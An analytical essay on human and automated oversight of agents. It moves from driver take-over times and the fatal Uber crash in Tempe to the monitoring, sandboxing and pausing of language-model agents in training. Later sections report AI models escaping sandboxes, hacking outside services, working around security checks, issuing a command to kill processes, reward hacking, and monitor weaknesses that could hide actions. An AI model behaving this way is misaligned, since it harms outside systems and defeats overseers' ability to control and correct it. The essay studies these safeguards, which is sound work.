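Studies of automated driving offer the most measurements of how quickly people take control from a machine. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined take-over time as the time from an alarm or critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Only five of the studies used a real car, and nearly all the others used simulators.

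The average across all experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. The table converts this and some of the other results into the distance a car covers before the driver acts.

| Condition | Average take-over time | Distance at 45 mph (20 m/s) | Distance at 67 mph (30 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest condition in any study | 0.69 s | 14 m | 21 m |
| Highly urgent situations | 2.25 s | 45 m | 68 m |
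| All conditions | 2.72 s | 55 m | 82 m |
| Driver holding a device | 3.61 s | 73 m | 108 m |
| Slowest condition in any study | 19.79 s | 398 m | 594 m |

Braking to a stop from 45 mph at 0.9 g, close to the limit on a dry road, then adds about 23 metres, for a total of 78 metres.

These averages partly reflect how long drivers chose to take. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and were in no hurry. In experiments that compared long and short warning periods, drivers with the longer period took 1.35 seconds more on average. The averages also hide slow individuals. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that collisions are outliers in the distribution, and that take-over time doesn't measure how well people drive afterwards.

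A quick response can be a poor one. The *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving at SAE levels 2 and 3 to manual control*, which covers 51 studies, links drivers' shorter take-over times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Difficult situations may partly explain this, since they could cause both haste and crashes.

In a fast environment, a person can't approve every action before the agent carries it out. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 27 actions in 2.72 seconds, and about seven even in the fastest condition. A mentor can prevent harm only if the danger becomes visible early enough for them to react and correct the action. The mentor needs little knowledge to prevent locally avoidable catastrophes, which a change of action can avert at the last moment, but may have almost no time to do it. In Pong,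 the mentor can watch the paddle approach the forbidden zone, but a driver may get no warning before a child runs out from behind a van.

### Slowing down, holding actions and warning the mentor

Slowing the environment works well in simulators. Giving a person 2.72 seconds for each action of an agent that acts ten times a second would stretch an hour of activity to 27 hours. A designer can't slow real traffic that much, but the vehicle can drive more slowly. At 25 mph, a driver with the average take-over time could stop within 37 metres instead of 78.

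A program could also hold doubtful actions until the mentor has judged them, as Saunders and colleagues suggested but did not test. Suppose the program holds one action in 1,000 and each judgement takes 0.8 seconds, as in Pong. An agent that acts ten times a second would produce 36 held actions in an hour of activity, which the mentor could judge in less than half a minute. But if the mentor checks only once an hour, the agent will usually reach a held action within a few minutes and wait for the rest of the hour.

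Holding actions for the mentor to review suits agents that can safely wait or do other work in the meantime. It could also help the mentor recognize danger, by giving them time to look at the last dozen moves together. It can't stop a dangerous action that the program fails to hold.

There is better evidence that warnings help people react. Zhang and colleagues found that an alarm shortened the average take-over time by 0.58 seconds in experiments that compared driving with and without one. Sounds and vibrations each shortened it by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual warning, though few studies made this comparison. Drivers who could anticipate the request to take over were about half a second faster.

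The *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving at SAE levels 2 and 3 to manual control*, which covers 51 studies, reports a larger effect, linking alerts to 65 per cent shorter take-over times. It also links urgent requests to 37 per cent longer times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found faster responses in urgent situations. The two analyses may have classified urgency differently. Zhang and colleagues based it mainly on the time left before a collision.

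### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated vehicle being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The table summarises the last seconds before the crash, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

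| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", ignoring her earlier positions after each change |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins to withhold braking for one second |
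| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had relied mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, not just to soften the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off in automated mode, because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the two systems' braking commands could conflict.

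The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, she was about 107 metres ahead and in clear view, and a driver with the average take-over time could have stopped in about 78 metres. But that average comes largely from people in experiments, many of whom had an alarm to respond to.

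A warning alone might have come too late. Volvo simulated how its disabled system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less than the average take-over time. Automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. It still suggests that when time is this short, a program that acts by itself protects better than one that warns a person.

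Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is weaker evidence of general safety because the engineers already knew which failure to fix.

### Watching when nothing goes wrong

The operator had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's vehicles had driven it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, she had gone 19 minutes without having to take control. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident on the previous lap, on the same section of road as the crash.

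The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine as they come to rely on it. Other operators also broke the rules. Uber checked its cabin videos infrequently, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still identified 18 who had violated its ban on phones.

An operator who looked away this much would miss about a third of the dangers that required an immediate response, if they were equally likely to arise at any moment. Dangers that develop slowly are easier to catch because most glances away are short. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times, and only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more.

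As an agent becomes safer, its mentor has less to do. A robot that acts ten times a second and attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps (the trained Pong agent's rate) needs to be stopped about every 2.8 hours. A robot ten times as safe needs to be stopped about every 28 hours, or once in three and a half working days. The mentor may then pay less attention and miss a larger share of the attempts, which could cancel out part of the improvement.

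Experiments support parts of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average take-over time, and that drivers were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. In the few studies that tested it, having their eyes closed beforehand added 1.19 seconds. These results show how much distraction slows drivers and how much recent practice helps, but not how quickly attention declines during uneventful hours. Zhang and colleagues left the duration of automated driving and the driver's drowsiness out of their analysis because many studies did not document them.

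After the crash, Uber changed how people supervised its cars:

- A second person now sits in the front passenger seat, records events and also watches the road. Uber had removed this role in autumn 2017, after a tablet made recording events simpler.
- A camera watches the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away for several seconds, it sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor.
- Nobody may spend more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and a break is compulsory after two. The previous limit was ten hours of driving.
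- Test vehicles drive at no more than 25 mph, and Volvo's warning and braking systems stay on.

The NTSB thought that the second person and the eye monitoring began to address the weaknesses in supervision, but it had no accident rates to show how much they helped. If two people each miss 34 per cent of dangers independently, both will miss only about 12 per cent. But two people on the same uneventful road may get bored at the same time, or each may rely on the other. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not whether someone facing the road is paying attention.

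Constant watching is even harder when one person supervises several robots. If the robots call for help, as in Hoque and colleagues' experiment, the mentor doesn't have to keep watching for danger, but is alerted only to the dangers that the robots detect.

### What a learner makes of being moved

Mentors have habits of intervening that a learner may misinterpret. In *Teaching by Intervention*, Ho, Littman and Austerweil asked 35 people to train a cartoon dog to reach its own bowl without crossing two lawns or eating from the neighbour's bowl. Participants could pick up the dog and put it down anywhere. The dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever they did.

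People intervened after 66 per cent of the dog's wrong steps and 6 per cent of its right ones. In 59 per cent of their interventions, they undid a mistake by putting the dog back where it had been, and in 15 per cent they corrected it by placing the dog where the right step would have taken it.

Ho and colleagues also simulated Q-learning agents that treated interventions in one of four ways. A "reset" learner learns as if its step led where it normally would and somebody then moved it. A "transition" learner learns as if its own step took it where the teacher put it. An "interruption" learner ignores the step, and a "disruption" learner works like a transition learner but adds a penalty of 1.

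The following example shows why this matters. Suppose that γ is 0.95, that the tile on the right route has a value of 9, and that unexplored values start at zero. The right step is then worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. If the teacher catches every mistake, the learner values the wrong step as follows:

| Interpretation | Value after undoing | Value after correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 |
| Transition | 8.12 | 8.55 |
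| Interruption | 0 | 0 |
| Disruption | 7.12 | 7.55 |

Correction fails with the transition learner, which comes to value the wrong step as highly as the right one because it has effectively learned that stepping onto the lawn takes it to the right tile. This stops being true as soon as the teacher leaves. The zeros also last only while the teacher catches every mistake. An interruption learner learns about wrong steps only from those the teacher misses. If the lawn leads to a reward, the learner will discover this from the missed steps, and the steps the teacher catches will do nothing to offset it.

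In the full simulations, undoing worked better than correcting under all four interpretations, and it worked best when the teacher rarely missed a mistake. The disruption learner learned fastest under a teacher who always intervened, but its performance dropped quickly when the teacher missed mistakes. A third strategy, in which the teacher starts the learner near the goal and gradually moves it further back, held up better when interventions were rare. But it worked poorly with the transition learner, which learned to rely on the teacher to move it towards the goal.

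People therefore tend to choose a good strategy but use it less consistently than a Q-learner needs. They let 34 per cent of mistakes pass, but crossing a lawn was only a minor error, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a mentor would miss a catastrophe. The participants could also undo a step, which is impossible if the learner has fallen off a cliff. The closest safe equivalent is to block the step and leave the agent where it is, as Abel and colleagues' program does. A takeover is more like a correction, so the training data should show which actions were the mentor's.

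People also use rewards in ways that learning algorithms aren't designed to handle. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 people also used them as guidance. For example, they rewarded an empty bowl on the shelf to tell the robot to use it next. The Q-learning algorithm credited the reward to what the robot had just done, so a mentor who used a reward to suggest the next step could reinforce a mistake.

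On average, 70 per cent of each person's messages were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly. They also gave more feedback as training went on, although this kind of learner benefits more from early feedback. These habits did little harm in a simple kitchen, where only one person failed to teach the task. In more dangerous settings, a mentor who prefers praise may penalise risky behaviour too rarely.

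Thomaz and colleagues suggested having the robot show more of what it has learned. They also planned to test a robot that responds to negative feedback by undoing its last action, so that teachers would see their criticism had an effect. Saunders and colleagues' scheme avoids part of the problem by attaching a penalty to every blocked action, so the mentor only has to decide whether to block.

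## Intervening in the training of language-model agents

One person could supervise each of Peng and colleagues' robots, but companies that train language models run many copies of each model at once. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It becomes an agent when a program carries out some of that text as commands, for example to run code or open a web page. Each command is called a tool call. During training, copies of the model attempt a task such as repairing a program, and a grader scores the results.

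If 1,000 copies of an agent each make one tool call every ten seconds, they make 360,000 calls an hour. A person who needed 0.8 seconds to judge each call, as in Pong, would take 80 hours to judge them all. Developers therefore rely on automatic monitors, limit what the copies can access, and stop whole runs. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the developers.

Training usually takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that developers can discard after each attempt, but they can't reset anything outside it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a model had instructions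 to post its results only in an internal channel but followed a benchmark's rules and published them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already read it, and six later record entries on the benchmark cite it.

### Watching sequences instead of single actions

The model that published its results could work on one problem for very long periods, and OpenAI's staff were trying it out internally. Many safety controls for such agents check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and referring sensitive ones to the user. OpenAI found that a series of actions could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved even when each action looked acceptable, much like the robot rearranging the chemical store. When a control blocked this model, the model often looked for another way to proceed, and in one case it wrote in its reasoning that it was working around a security check.

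OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, the record of what the model has done so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The user has to recognise a danger that may be spread over hours of work, and has a reason to want that work finished.

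To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no counts, miss rate or false-alarm rate. The comparison is rough because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The situations also came from failures OpenAI already knew about, a weakness shared by Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with revised software.

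One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but it might have done damage otherwise. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi raises a related objection to OpenAI's later guidelines, arguing that an attempt should count as an incident even if something stops it.

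OpenAI restored limited access and says it saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It was also adjusting the monitor, aiming to interrupt people less often without weakening the protection, but it published no figures that would show whether it succeeded.

### From an alert to a stop

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that intervenes without waiting for a person. Anthropic built it after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It monitors for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

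Ending the task is stricter than the action pruning in Road Runner, which let the agent choose again. If a persistent model could keep choosing, it would have many chances to find an action the classifier misses. Ending the task removes those further chances for that copy of the model, but other copies still have their own.

Anthropic uses a modified version during reinforcement learning, designed to give the model no incentive to evade it, but does not explain the modification. Road Runner shows why such an incentive matters.

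Anthropic gives no error rates for either version. It searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had used configuration mistakes. This is evidence about the sandbox, but it doesn't show how many escape attempts the classifier would catch.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors training in several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

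Checking calls in two stages reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous calls than the first stage would alone. In a hypothetical system with 360,000 harmless calls an hour, if the first stage flags 1 per cent of them and the second clears 99 per cent of those flagged, staff receive 36 false alarms an hour instead of 3,600. But both stages must catch a dangerous call, so if each catches 95 per cent of them and their errors are independent, the system catches about 90 per cent.

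OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams are thus expected to stop the activity when in doubt, whereas Uber's software delayed braking while it checked the hazard. Still, an hour can pass before anyone stops the run, enough time for the 1,000 copies in the example to make another 360,000 calls.

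In September, a research model reached an outside chatbot during a training run, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The monitor detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as expected, which left people confused about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A lower miss rate would not have shortened that delay, because the monitor had already caught the problem.

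OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend a live monitor with high recall, an alert that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the run, and transcripts stored where nobody can alter them. A post by thezvi says that the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve a run. These are recommendations, so they offer no evidence of how well the safeguards work.

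OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping runs, which it describes in *Control Room*. Every job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Once a person or a monitor stops the job, the model can produce no more output for it. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's other code may keep running, so the method doesn't depend on the job obeying a shutdown instruction. If Control Room fails, model output stops too. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied first to research on frontier models.

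OpenAI says output ends within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. In the example, that is still enough time for 3,500 tool calls. The limit also excludes the time people take to decide, which was part of the problem in September. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or the number of false alarms.

### Reading the model's reasoning

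Unlike the Atari Blocker, a monitor of a language model can often read a chain of thought that the model writes before it acts, which may include a plan to bypass a control. This helps only while the text reflects what the model will do. If the grader rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, the model may learn to leave out its intentions. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders.

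Anthropic and OpenAI have both broken this rule by accident. Anthropic traced its mistake to several configuration errors. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer from Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of a similar mistake. That analysis includes evidence that OpenAI's models had not become harder to monitor. More capable models may still be harder to monitor for other reasons. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI found monitoring becomes more difficult as capabilities grow.

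### Restricting the environment and repairing the rewards

A sandbox prevents harm without anyone having to judge each action, because a command can't harm a system it can't reach. This protection fails if the agent can get out of the sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access and that the Hugging Face incident showed the danger of relying on sandboxing alone. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI reports using its strongest models to search for weaknesses in the barriers.

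The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, checked some of this and found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

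Better rewards can reduce the number of dangerous actions an agent attempts. Anthropic suspects that its incidents were partly due to flawed training environments, in which a model can earn a reward by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated scenarios, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The test supports the explanation, but Anthropic ran it itself, and ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed environments.

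In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and configuration errors. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms.

Developers can also undo what a model has learned. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of cheating, then resumed from an earlier copy with changed environments. Going back to an earlier copy does not repair any damage a model has done outside its sandbox.

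### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted training on a larger scale. The table is based on their own accounts and on press reports of them.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities | Unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations | A research model's limited internet access during training |
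| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Certain training, evaluation and other use of the most capable models with tools |
| Duration | Two weeks | Several weeks | At least six days |
| Outcome | OpenAI announced the completed pause on 18 August | Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |

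The two-week figure for August understates how much OpenAI stopped. OpenAI first halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then reviewed them one by one. The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

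The length of the September pause is less certain. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) dates it to 20 September. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September, six days before training resumed.

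A pause prevents every attempt while it lasts, but any later benefit depends on what the developer fixes during it. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring in August, but a model still got out of its sandbox in September, though the monitor detected it. In a statement reported by InfoCom, OpenAI said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

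Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch.

### Classifiers that approve actions for the user

Similar classifiers supervise agents after training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve an action, but in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic lists auto-mode classifiers among the protections for the most autonomous agents its own staff use. Its August document doesn't report how often these classifiers let dangerous actions through or stop useful work.

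The arrangement resembles Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, but the Blocker only had to recognise one fixed catastrophe. Whether a programming agent may delete a folder depends on what the user asked for, so the classifier needs both the user's request and the agent's command as input. Human approvals would be imperfect training examples, because people who approve a long series of harmless commands may stop reading them.

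The agents also respond differently to being blocked. The Road Runner agent found its gap because training kept changing its policy. A deployed language model normally keeps the same parameters throughout a session, so a block doesn't train it, but it can read the refusal and try something else at the next step, as OpenAI's long-running model did. A test that presents each dangerous action once would not measure these further attempts.

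Counting the harmful actions that oversight missed is also harder. An Atari game records every lost life, including any the Blocker failed to prevent, but there is no complete record of what an agent does on a computer network. After the July incident, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.
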